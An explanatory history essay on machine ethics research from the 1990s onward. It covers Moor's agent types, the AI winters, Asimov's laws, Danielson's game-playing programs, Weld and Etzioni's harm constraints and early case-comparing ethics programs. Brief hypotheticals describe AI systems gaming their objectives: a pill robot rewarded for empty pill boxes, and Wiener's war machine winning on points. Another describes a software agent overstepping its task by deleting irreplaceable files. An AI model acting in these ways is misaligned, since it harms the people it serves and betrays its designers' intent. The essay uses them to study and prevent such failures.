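# The growth of machine ethics research after the AI winters, from the 1990s to 2026

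## What machine ethics is, and what the AI winters were

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own behaviour is ethically acceptable. Researchers ask whether a programmer can write a moral theory into a robot, or whether a program can learn from examples to tell right from wrong. Some of them design artificial moral agents, which are machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Machine ethics became a recognised research field between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, after funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and confidence in it had twice fallen sharply. Such a period is called an "AI winter". Whether the growth of machine ethics was a revival depends on what work existed before the winters.

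### Machine ethics and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes machines as objects, which people use well or badly, from machines as subjects, which act well or badly themselves. Machine ethics is about machines as subjects. An example helps to separate it from neighbouring fields with similar names. Suppose a hospital gives its patients a robot that reminds them to take their medicine, and one patient refuses a dose.

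Machine ethics covers what the robot should do next (nag, drop the matter or tell the doctor) and how its builders could get it to choose well. Computer ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use computers, including whether the hospital may sell the robot's log of missed doses. Robot ethics, or roboethics, deals with the ethical questions robots raise, mostly about the people who design and use them, such as whether it is right to leave a lonely patient with a robot for company. AI ethics covers every ethical question about AI, so machine ethics is a small part of it. Another part is whether the software that allots the robots favours richer patients.

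AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and values their designers or users intend. Here, an alignment researcher might ask how to stop a robot that scores a point for every empty pill box from encouraging patients to flush the pills away. Alignment and machine ethics overlap a good deal, but a machine that does exactly what a malicious owner intends is aligned with that owner and still behaves badly.

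Writers use the term more loosely than these definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is often unclear whether "machine ethics" means all of AI ethics or a part of it. A broad definition may include mere product safety, while a very demanding one may describe machines that do not exist. Some writers also use "robot ethics" for what others call machine ethics, which makes it harder to count papers by their labels.

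### Moor's four kinds of agent

The field's standard vocabulary comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), he classified machines by how ethics enters into what they do. He restated the classification for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Calling a watch an agent is a stretch, but the category mainly serves to mark the bottom of the scale. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design by engineers, usually as safety features. Examples are a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right sum, and an aircraft with an alarm that sounds when the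 ground is too close.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical knowledge and reasons with it. It can identify the ethically relevant facts in many situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between its principles. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and must decide whom to help first. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

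Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, arguing that implicit ones were too modest a goal and full ones might never exist. Moor rejected the objection that a machine needs consciousness or free will to do ethics, pointing out that a chess program has neither and still plays well because it gets the relevant information and processes it properly. Moor proposed to judge a robot's ethical competence one area at a time, mainly by asking whether it can justify its decisions as persuasively as a good human decision-maker. The objection Moor took most seriously was the practical one that ethics depends heavily on common-sense knowledge, which the computers of 2009 had little of.

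The steps on this scale are very unequal. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes a small step from ethical-impact to implicit agents, a much bigger one to explicit agents, and "a huge gulf" before full agents. Most arguments about whether machine ethics has achieved anything are about the middle step, and they depend on how much reasoning a program must do to count as an explicit agent.

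Cutting across Moor's scale is a distinction about method. In a *top-down* approach the builders choose a moral theory or a set of rules and program it in. A simple utilitarian machine, for instance, could score each available action by

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

where the sum runs over everyone the action affects and displeasure counts as negative. The machine then picks the action with the highest total. The arithmetic is trivial, but someone has to supply the numbers, and the consequences of an action have no natural stopping point. Rule-based versions have a different trouble, since rules conflict and somebody must say which one gives way.

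In a *bottom-up* approach, the machine acquires its ethics from examples or experience, for example through neural network training or an evolutionary process that keeps the better-behaved programs. Nobody has to write down the ethical theory, but people cannot easily tell what the machine has learned or predict what it will do in an unfamiliar case. Hybrid designs fix some values in advance and let the machine learn the rest. Moor thought conventional programming was perhaps the best route to an explicit ethical agent, but he did not rule out learning.

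### The two winters, and the doubt about the first

The usual chronology puts the first AI winter at about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s.

Accounts of the first AI winter generally begin with the Lighthill report. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the state of AI. He delivered the report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. It divided the subject into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly building robots to mimic human skills in toy settings. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing work in the first two areas and very little in the bridge, and without a bridge there was no single science of AI to fund. His chief technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion." As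 a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows so fast that searching through them becomes hopeless.

Lighthill was not a disinterested judge. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used the council's correspondence to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's strong steer but leaves open how much difference it made.

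In the United States the causes were different. An official panel had already severely criticised machine translation in 1966, and funding for it largely ended. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), supported a few favoured AI laboratories with hardly any conditions until 1973, when Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose.

Funding was certainly cut, but the cuts may not have amounted to a winter. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, that the field as a whole grew throughout the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the main American special interest group for AI, rose from 1,241 when the Lighthill report came out to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than half over the nine years to 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence"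 also became steadily more common in English-language books. These figures measure interest rather than funding, so they cannot show that the big laboratories were unharmed, and Haigh does not claim that they were. But people from those laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, so their bad decade came to be seen as a bad decade for the whole field.

Nobody disputes the second winter, which followed a boom in expert systems. These programs apply hundreds of if-then rules that "knowledge engineers" gather by interviewing specialists. The leading example was XCON, which configured orders for the computer maker DEC. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Many start-ups appeared, some of which sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of American AI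 researchers. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project led governments to spend more, and in 1983 DARPA launched a large Strategic Computing Initiative whose goals included self-driving military vehicles.

*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's 2024 sequel in Communications of the ACM, traces what went wrong. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems. Around 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up with the Lisp machines and destroyed the market for them. At the end of that year DARPA gave up on its autonomous land vehicle. The term "AI winter", modelled on "nuclear winter", was already in use. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott had mentioned it on a conference panel in 1984, when he described a worst case in which funding disappeared and "everybody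 hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

Sources disagree about when the winter ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one long winter from about 1975 to 1995, while Haigh describes a two-decade slump that began in the late 1980s. By 2010, on Haigh's figures, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. This history mostly describes Britain and the United States, since South Korean funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

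If the winter ended in the mid-1990s, most of the formative period of machine ethics came after it. If it lasted until about 2010, that whole period fell inside it, and "after the AI winters" is the wrong description. A field can still start during a winter. According to the summary line of another Haigh column, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, lost faith in the dominant approaches "created space for new ideas".

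### What existed before 1990

Most early machine ethics was fiction. In 1942 Isaac Asimov published three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. This is a top-down ethics with a strict order of priority, and Moor counts Asimov's robots as explicit ethical agents. Asimov's own plots repeatedly showed that it is also a poor ethics. Moor points out that the first law, taken literally, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm and to interfere with any human plan that carries some risk.

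The computer scientist Ashok Goel writes in *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* that for much of the twentieth century, concern about the ethics of AI was mostly limited to writers of fiction and fantasy. One exception was a serious argument between scientists. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal Science in May 1960. In it he imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns. Learning increases the danger because learning machines may "develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers," in the words printed under the paper's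 title (Wiener).

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that improved with practice, published a refutation in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. This does not answer Wiener, because the war machine could do its damage without a will if it had a badly chosen goal and some skill at reaching it. Neither man proposed giving machines an ethics. Wiener's worry belongs to what people now call alignment, and Samuel's insistence that the responsibility stays with people would fit within computer ethics.

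The proposal came from a science journalist. In *A Question of Responsibility*, an AI Magazine article that opens with Asimov, Waldrop (1987) argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers mean them to, so it would be better to think about those values explicitly and perhaps develop "a theory and practice of machine ethics". As a technical starting point, Waldrop pointed to Jaime Carbonell's work, which had shown how a hierarchy of goals could steer a program's reasoning. A similar hierarchy might be made to hold ethical concepts. Waldrop's article appeared thirteen years before the 2000 essay by J. Storrs Hall that a rival account credits with introducing the term "machine ethics". Hall, rather than Waldrop, may still have introduced the term to the people who went on to build the field, but showing this would take evidence about who read and cited whom.

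### What "revival" could mean

Machine ethics could only have resumed after an AI winter if a research programme had existed before it and then stopped. The evidence would be ethical reasoning systems, grants or research groups from before a winter, a visible gap, and later researchers who built on the old work and cited it. Asimov's laws, an exchange in Science and a journalist's tentative remark are not enough to show this. In 1987 Waldrop was asking for a theory and practice of machine ethics, and did not think there was one to report on.

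Alternatively, machine ethics may have been a new field, and "revival" a loose word for growth that happened to follow a slump in AI. In that case, the field's first meetings, first dedicated journal issues and first working systems should have dates close together. Its founders should cite moral philosophy, science fiction and general AI, but very little earlier technical work on machine morality, because very little existed.

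The remaining possibility is that existing concerns got a new name. If so, the same people, or at least the same questions, should appear under different headings before and after the change, and papers labelled "machine ethics" should increase faster than work on the subject. McDermott's joke about renamed projects is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Haigh notes that neural network research continued through the lean years as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", so a count of papers labelled AI would have left it out. A count of papers labelled "machine ethics" may also leave out older work published under other names, and a sudden rise in the count may partly reflect a change of fashion in titles.

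## What the first papers and books argued, 1991 to 2004

Four years after Waldrop's article, James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, took up the same subject without citing it. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), he asked what top-level instructions people should give to robots that roam freely. He had no robot or program. He went through the main families of moral theory and asked what a programmer would need to implement each one.

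### Moral theories as program specifications

Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results. A robot that followed one would need a description of the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a way to score the outcomes. Gips pointed out that only the scoring is ethics. The prediction is ordinary AI, and extremely hard. He wrote the score in a general form,

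Σ wᵢ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the good that comes to person i and wᵢ is how much that person counts. Different weights give different moralities. Suppose an action would give a robot's owner 3 units of well-being and cost each of two strangers 2. If only the owner counts, the score is 3 and the robot goes ahead. If everyone counts equally, the score is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and it holds back. Gips also considered extra weight for the badly off, which answers the complaint that utilitarianism can be unjust, and extra weight for friends and family, which is how he suspected most people really think. He left open who counts as a person at all.

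Deontological theories judge the action itself, usually by rules. Gips's main example was a list of ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "Don't kill" and "Keep your promise". Rules can conflict, as when keeping a promise would cause somebody pain, and Gert allowed an exception wherever an impartial rational person could advocate publicly allowing it. Gips thought this was reasonable but didn't know how to program it. He still thought rules were more promising than consequences, because nobody can measure happiness in units that can be added across people. His third family was virtue ethics, in which a person becomes good through practice. He noticed that this suited neural networks, so his paper already contains both the top-down and the bottom-up approach.

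The weakness of every approach is that it still leaves the hard choices to the programmer. Gips called his paper speculative and hoped that the attempt would at least show how vague the theories are, since people often discover that they don't understand a procedure only when they try to program it. He also suggested that an ethical reasoning program might work best as an adviser to people, a much less demanding role than running a robot.

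### Danielson's programmed players

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson did write programs. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), set out to show that moral players can beat amoral ones in games where self-interest seems to lead everyone astray. The most important was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, a discussion of the book by a legal philosopher in Munich, gives these payoffs, with the row player's score first:

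| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Repeated play is one well-known way to encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played each other many times, and the winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Danielson spent most of a weekend trying to write a program that would beat it, but failed. He did not count tit for tat as moral, though, since it cooperates only to gain later. He wanted programs that would cooperate even if they met only once, so he let each one read the other's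 code to work out what the other would do.

Four types of player matter most:

- An *unconditional cooperator* always cooperates.
- An *unconditional defector* always defects.
- A *conditional cooperator*, an idea of the philosopher David Gauthier, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return, and otherwise defects.
- A *reciprocal cooperator*, Danielson's own invention, cooperates only if the other player would return cooperation and would also punish defection.

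The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how Danielson's versions of the last two fare against the others. With Philipps's payoffs, the row player scores as follows:

| | vs unconditional cooperator | vs unconditional defector | vs conditional cooperator | vs reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
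| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator ranks first, but it outscores the conditional cooperator only against unconditional cooperators. It detects that an unconditional cooperator would cooperate even if cheated, so it cheats and scores 3. The conditional cooperator cooperates because the other player will, and scores 2. Without unconditional cooperators, the two strategies tie.

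The totals assume one player of each type, and the ranking can change with the mix. Let u be the share of unconditional cooperators in a population, and k the combined share of conditional and reciprocal cooperators. Then the differences in average score are

reciprocal cooperator − conditional cooperator = u

reciprocal cooperator − unconditional defector = k

conditional cooperator − unconditional defector = k − u.

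A reciprocal cooperator never does worse than a defector, but a conditional cooperator does worse than a defector whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber the players who cooperate selectively. In a population of 60% unconditional cooperators, 20% conditional cooperators and 20% defectors, the conditional cooperators average 1.8 and the defectors 2.2.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster", understandably, since it gains all its extra points by exploiting unconditional cooperators. Danielson argued in its defence that kindness to unconditional cooperators sustains the defectors that exploit them. Gauthier compared this to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. Philipps applied the same reasoning to German politics, where it would mean getting rid of asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their targets. This seems to me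 to refute any claim that the winning strategy is moral because it wins.

When two reciprocal cooperators meet, each has to know what the other would do before it can decide, so programs that simulate each other can loop forever without making a move. The 2 in the bottom right-hand cell of the score table assumes that this problem has been fixed. Danielson built approximate versions that cooperate with their own copies, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his conditional cooperator still cannot play every possible opponent. Philipps proposed that two players stuck in this way cooperate by default if they follow the same rule, and he credited Danielson with a narrower version of this proposal.

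The result also depends on the game. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, but mutual defection, where neither swerves, is the worst outcome for both. A bully does well in this game by swerving only when the other driver won't. According to an encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality*, early writers such as Danielson expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, and later writers expected less.

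Danielson showed that a program can follow a conditional principle and do better as a result. His programs represent only a table of four outcomes, however, and nothing about people or harm. The book is therefore better evidence about whether morality can be rational than about how to make a hospital robot behave well.

### Asimov's laws as an engineering problem

Within about two years of Asimov's death in April 1992, two publications had addressed whether anyone could use his laws. The first was *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article in the magazine IEEE Computer by Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant. Clarke (1993) treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments on a design for controlling machines.

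Clarke sorted the failures by cause. Some come from definitions, because a robot has to decide who is human and what counts as harm, and whoever programs those definitions can change what a law means without changing its text. Others arise because almost any useful action carries some risk to someone, so the robot has to use judgement. Laws can also deadlock. In the story that introduced them, a weak order sends a robot towards danger and a strong self-preservation drive pushes it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. Finally, a law that applies to each robot separately may not prevent harm that robots cause together. In one novel, a robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk, a second robot serves it, and a person dies of poison although neither robot knew it was doing harm.

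Clarke then tried to write down the extra laws that the stories assume. Robots must obey the robots ranked above them and perform the duties in their programming. They must not help make a robot that is exempt from the laws, and they must not act unless the laws govern the action. Each added law closes a gap but makes the full set harder to interpret. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots.

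That conclusion is stronger than Clarke's evidence. Asimov admitted that he made his laws ambiguous enough to keep producing plots, so their failure in his stories is weak evidence against rules in general. Clarke's catalogue is still a useful checklist for anyone writing rules. Most of his practical advice, on professional codes, legal liability and the interests of people whom a system affects, belongs to computer ethics.

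Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington instead narrowed the problem to one they could solve. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with a software agent that is ordered to free up disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. The agent's planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. Weld and Etzioni considered giving it a utility function, a numerical score for every state, but in the worst case the planner would then have to examine every possible plan to find the best. They settled for constraints that any acceptable plan must satisfy.

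The main constraint is *dont-disturb(C)*, where C is a logical sentence such as "every file either exists or is on backup tape". A plan satisfies it if, for every step of the plan and every particular case of C (each file, in the example),

if the case was true at the start, it is still true after that step.

Violations are judged against the starting state, so the agent must not create new ones but need not fix existing ones. This has the advantage that two dont-disturb constraints, unlike two flat commands, can never contradict each other, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies both.

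Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect of that action against each constraint. Deleting the file paper.tex would make "paper.tex exists" false, which violates the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, ignore the threat. Here the file does exist, so this fails.
2. *Confront*: if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, make sure the condition is false. Deletion has no such condition.
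3. *Evade*: arrange matters so that the effect no longer breaks the constraint. The agent can copy the file to tape and then delete it.
4. *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

A weaker constraint, *restore(C)*, requires the agent to tidy up after itself. For example, the agent may uncompress a file while it works as long as it compresses the file again by the end. Dont-disturb always overrides the user's order, and the user's order always overrides restore. Checking one action against one constraint is fast, since the time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But the constraints can still make the whole search much longer, because forbidding the easy plans may leave only obscure ones.

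Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they had made the problem tractable by assuming that the planner has complete and correct information, that only its own actions change the world, and that every action has a predictable result. Hardly any robot works under those conditions. They had more trouble with the second half of Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. An agent that tried to prevent every harm might spend all its time looking for danger and never do any work, and they expected users to find it extremely annoying.

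The larger gap is in the definition of harm, which covers only what a person has listed in advance. On Moor's later scale, the planner looks like an implicit ethical agent with unusually flexible safety features. It reasons about constraints, but would do so in the same way if they protected something worthless. Still, the 1994 paper turned one of Asimov's clauses into a definition that other programmers could implement or criticise, which none of the other early texts on real-world harm had done. Robohub reports that Etzioni later rewrote the three laws for AI. His new first rule makes an AI system subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, so it relies on the legal system instead of the planner.

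### The moral Turing test

James Moor published *Is Ethics Computable?* in the journal *Metaphilosophy* in 1995, eleven years before his classification of ethical agents. To a computer scientist, a problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure always finishes with the right answer. Applied to ethics, the question has two parts that are easy to confuse: whether the procedure would finish, and whether anyone could agree on which answers are right.

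Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in 2000. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Allen recalled how the paper came about. A leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article. He was a philosopher of mind who mostly studied animal cognition, so he recruited Varner, an ethicist, and began by asking whether a machine could compute the theories of Kant or Bentham.

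They pointed out that ethicists disagree about which theory is correct, and that the theories make demands no computer can meet. As Allen put it in the interview, there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action. So they considered judging a machine by its performance, as Alan Turing had proposed to do for intelligence. A machine passes Turing's test if an interrogator exchanging messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. A moral version could restrict the conversation to moral questions, but this would reward a machine for talking well about ethics, regardless of how it acted.

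Their alternative, the comparative moral Turing test, is based on conduct. *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 survey by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, describes the procedure. A judge sees pairs of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and says which is less moral. The machine passes if the judge picks the human's action more often.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this test's standard may be too low. People often behave badly, and the public is likely to be much less forgiving of a machine than of a person. Counting pairs also hides how bad the failures are. Suppose the judge sees 100 pairs and finds the human's action worse in 60. The machine passes, even if one of its 40 failures was a killing and all 60 human failures were white lies. Requiring perfection would put the standard out of reach because of the computing problem, and their paper does not work out a standard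 in between.

Bohn defended the moral Turing test in *The Moral Turing Test*, and he was still exchanging replies about it with the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in 2024 and 2025. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* raises a different worry, that a test of outward performance might strip "moral" of part of its meaning. This has already happened to "thinking", since people now call phones and cars smart without supposing them to be thoughtful or wise.

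### Agents without minds

J. Storrs Hall's 2000 essay *Ethics for Machines* looks much further ahead than the *Prolegomena*. Hall expected machines to become more intelligent than people and argued that people should give them consciences before that happens. He was optimistic that such machines could turn out morally better than their makers. He used evolution to explain why ethics exists, arguing that moral codes persist because groups that have them do well. This is the weak part of the essay, because a code can help a group flourish and still be vile to outsiders, so its survival does not justify it. Nothing guarantees, either, that competition among machines will favour the codes people want them to have.

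By 2004, when *Towards Machine Ethics* gave the field its name, philosophers had turned to whether a machine could be a moral agent. Gips had raised the question in 1991 by asking whether a robot that follows a program, and so perhaps has no free will, could be ethical. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders answered it in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) by defining moral agents in a way that doesn't require them to have minds.

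Floridi and Sanders argued that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. At a given level, an agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it lacks consciousness and free will. They also separated accountability from responsibility. A program can be accountable as the source of a harm, and people can correct, disconnect or delete it. Responsibility, which involves praise and blame, requires intentions and stays with humans.

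The definition lets researchers discuss the morality of software without first solving the problem of consciousness. It is also very broad, and whether a program meets it can depend on the observer. A program that seems to a user to change its own rules may seem to its programmer to follow one fixed rule, so it could count as a moral agent for the user but not for the programmer. Critics feared that calling machines agents helps people avoid blame for what they build. Allen took that worry seriously but thought the odd phrase "artificial moral agent" might equally make users wary.

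### Dates and reference lists

Five of these eight texts date from 1991 to 1995, which falls within the second AI winter even by the shorter dating of it. If they were part of a revival, they should mention the earlier work being revived.

Gips, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni do not mention an AI winter. Gips borrowed the language of the expert-systems boom, wondering whether a knowledge engineer should follow Mother Teresa around and turn her reasoning into a program. Clarke dismissed artificial intelligence as an unneeded "chimera" and preferred machines that complement people. Weld and Etzioni thanked the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation for grants, so AI planning research still had some funding during the lean years.

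Their references don't point to a lost research programme either. Gips cites moral philosophers, Asimov and two other talks at the same 1991 workshop. He calls those talks first steps in a "new field" and says that one of them, by Jack Adams-Webber and Ken Ford, presented the first actual computer system of the kind that he had heard of. Asimov wrote or edited 21 of the 29 items in the reference list to the first part of Clarke's article. Weld and Etzioni cite Asimov once and otherwise cite almost only work on AI and software safety. They found forerunners of their two constraints in earlier work on planning, including a 1988 doctoral thesis on conflicts between goals. Work on their technique had therefore continued through the winter, although nobody had been calling it ethics.

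Danielson's work draws on game theory and Gauthier's moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces conditional strategies like his to Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study them systematically, and one of Howard's strategies amounts to reciprocal cooperation. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* describes a forerunner from before the first winter, an essay with "Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots" in its title, which was included in a 1965 collection by Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of cybernetics. The entry calls the essay a sketch and an early speculation. The essay adds to the evidence that people had the idea of machine ethics before the winters, but it is little evidence of a research programme.

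The early authors hardly cite one another either. Clarke does not mention Gips or Danielson, and Weld and Etzioni mention none of the three, although two of the four publications are about Asimov's three laws. Timing explains some of this. Gips's paper was a workshop talk until the collection *Android Epistemology* came out in 1995, and Clarke's second part appeared only months before Weld and Etzioni's paper. A citation can also be missing because the reference list was kept short. The version of *Towards the Ethical Robot* reprinted in a 2011 anthology has a longer list, which adds two 1980s books on computers and legal reasoning, a neighbouring subject that the earlier version had left out.

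Some works replied directly to earlier ones. Philipps answered Danielson within two years. Seven years after Weld and Etzioni published their paper, subtitled "a call to arms", Pynadath and Tambe presented an explicit response, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), at a workshop on software agents.

Nobody can tell from these texts how many people read them. The list of founding texts was also compiled by later researchers, who chose what looked important once the field existed and did not all choose the same works. In a 2019 introduction to a journal issue on machine ethics, Winfield and colleagues wrote that the earliest works on the subject were less than 20 years old, which excludes Gips, Danielson, Clarke, and Weld and Etzioni.

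## What was built, from case-comparing programs to learning agents

While Weld and Etzioni were defining harm for a software agent, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh were writing a program that compared ethical dilemmas. The program grew out of research on AI and law, where Ashley's 1987 doctoral thesis had modelled how lawyers argue from precedents. Some medical ethicists had also recently revived casuistry, which settles a moral problem by comparing it with clearer cases. One strand of technical work therefore continued through the second winter, although it was at first about law.

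### Programs that compare cases

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and prints a comparison of them. In one example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers in mid-season that the star player is three months over the age limit and must decide whether to report the player.

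A person first has to encode each story: who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it affects, and the reasons for and against. Truth-Teller also has a catalogue of about 80 human relationships and a family tree of reasons, with fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. It then works in four phases:

1. *Alignment* matches the reasons in the two stories. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry's opponents have a right to a game played by the rules. Both reasons descend from fairness, so the program pairs them. Terry's wish to set children an example has no partner.
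2. *Qualification* labels each reason by how serious the consequences are, how much trust and duty the relationship involves, and whether the reason is altruistic and principled.
3. *Marshalling* selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning.
4. *Interpretation* turns the selection into English.

One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more serious, or if it rates higher on at least one of the other labels and lower on none. This rule avoids weighing trust against altruism, but it leaves many pairs of reasons unranked. For Victor and Terry, the program prints an argument each way without recommending what either man should do. Victor's fairness reason is stronger, because clients trust their lawyers more than baseball teams trust the opposing coach. Terry's reasons for honesty are all unselfish, while Victor partly hopes to win goodwill.

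Five ethicists graded 20 of these comparisons, chosen from random pairs of cases, and two written by people. The graders knew that some texts were human but not which. The program's comparisons averaged 6.3 out of 10 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, against 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8 for the human texts. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. These results are a rough guide at best, because there were only two human texts and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. One of the graders, Carson Strong, had also devised the method of comparing cases that McLaren and Ashley hoped eventually to automate. Several graders complained that the program's comparisons included no "what if?" questions.

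McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. Engineers' codes of conduct contain principles, such as putting public safety first, that nobody can define precisely enough for a computer to deduce what follows from them. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) instead defines each principle by the past cases in which experts applied it and the particular facts they linked it to. Given a new case, SIROCCO searches for similar facts and returns the principles and precedents that seem relevant.

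SIROCCO outperformed a version of itself without the links between principles and facts, and a program that only searched the full text. The first comparison is more informative because it shows that the links themselves helped. SIROCCO still did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. McLaren designed it to leave the decision to its user because he thought ethical problems were too ill-defined for deduction.

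### A patient refuses treatment

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a program that would give an answer. They and another computer scientist, Chris Armen, set out their method in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), where they argued that trying to make ethics computable would benefit ethics as well as AI.

They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of *prima facie* duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty wins. The team proposed to learn such a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree, and chose medicine because ethicists agree more often there.

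In their dilemma, a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker can either try again to persuade the patient or accept the refusal. The worker has three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The program scores each action on each duty from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

Suppose a patient with a dangerous infection refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear. The fear makes the refusal less than fully autonomous, so pressing the patient violates autonomy only mildly. Plausible scores would be:

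| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respect autonomy** | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| **Avoid harm** | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| **Do good** | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program uses only the last column. It has to learn which sets of differences make the first action better than the second.

It does this with inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. The team supplied four cases in which the first of two actions was right. Swapping the actions in each case gave four more examples in which the first action was wrong. The learner starts with the rule that every action is better than every other, which covers all eight examples. It then adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers only the four in which the first action is right. Each condition sets a minimum for one of the differences.

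The rule it found was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if

the decision is not fully autonomous, **and** accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm at all or severely violate the duty to do good.

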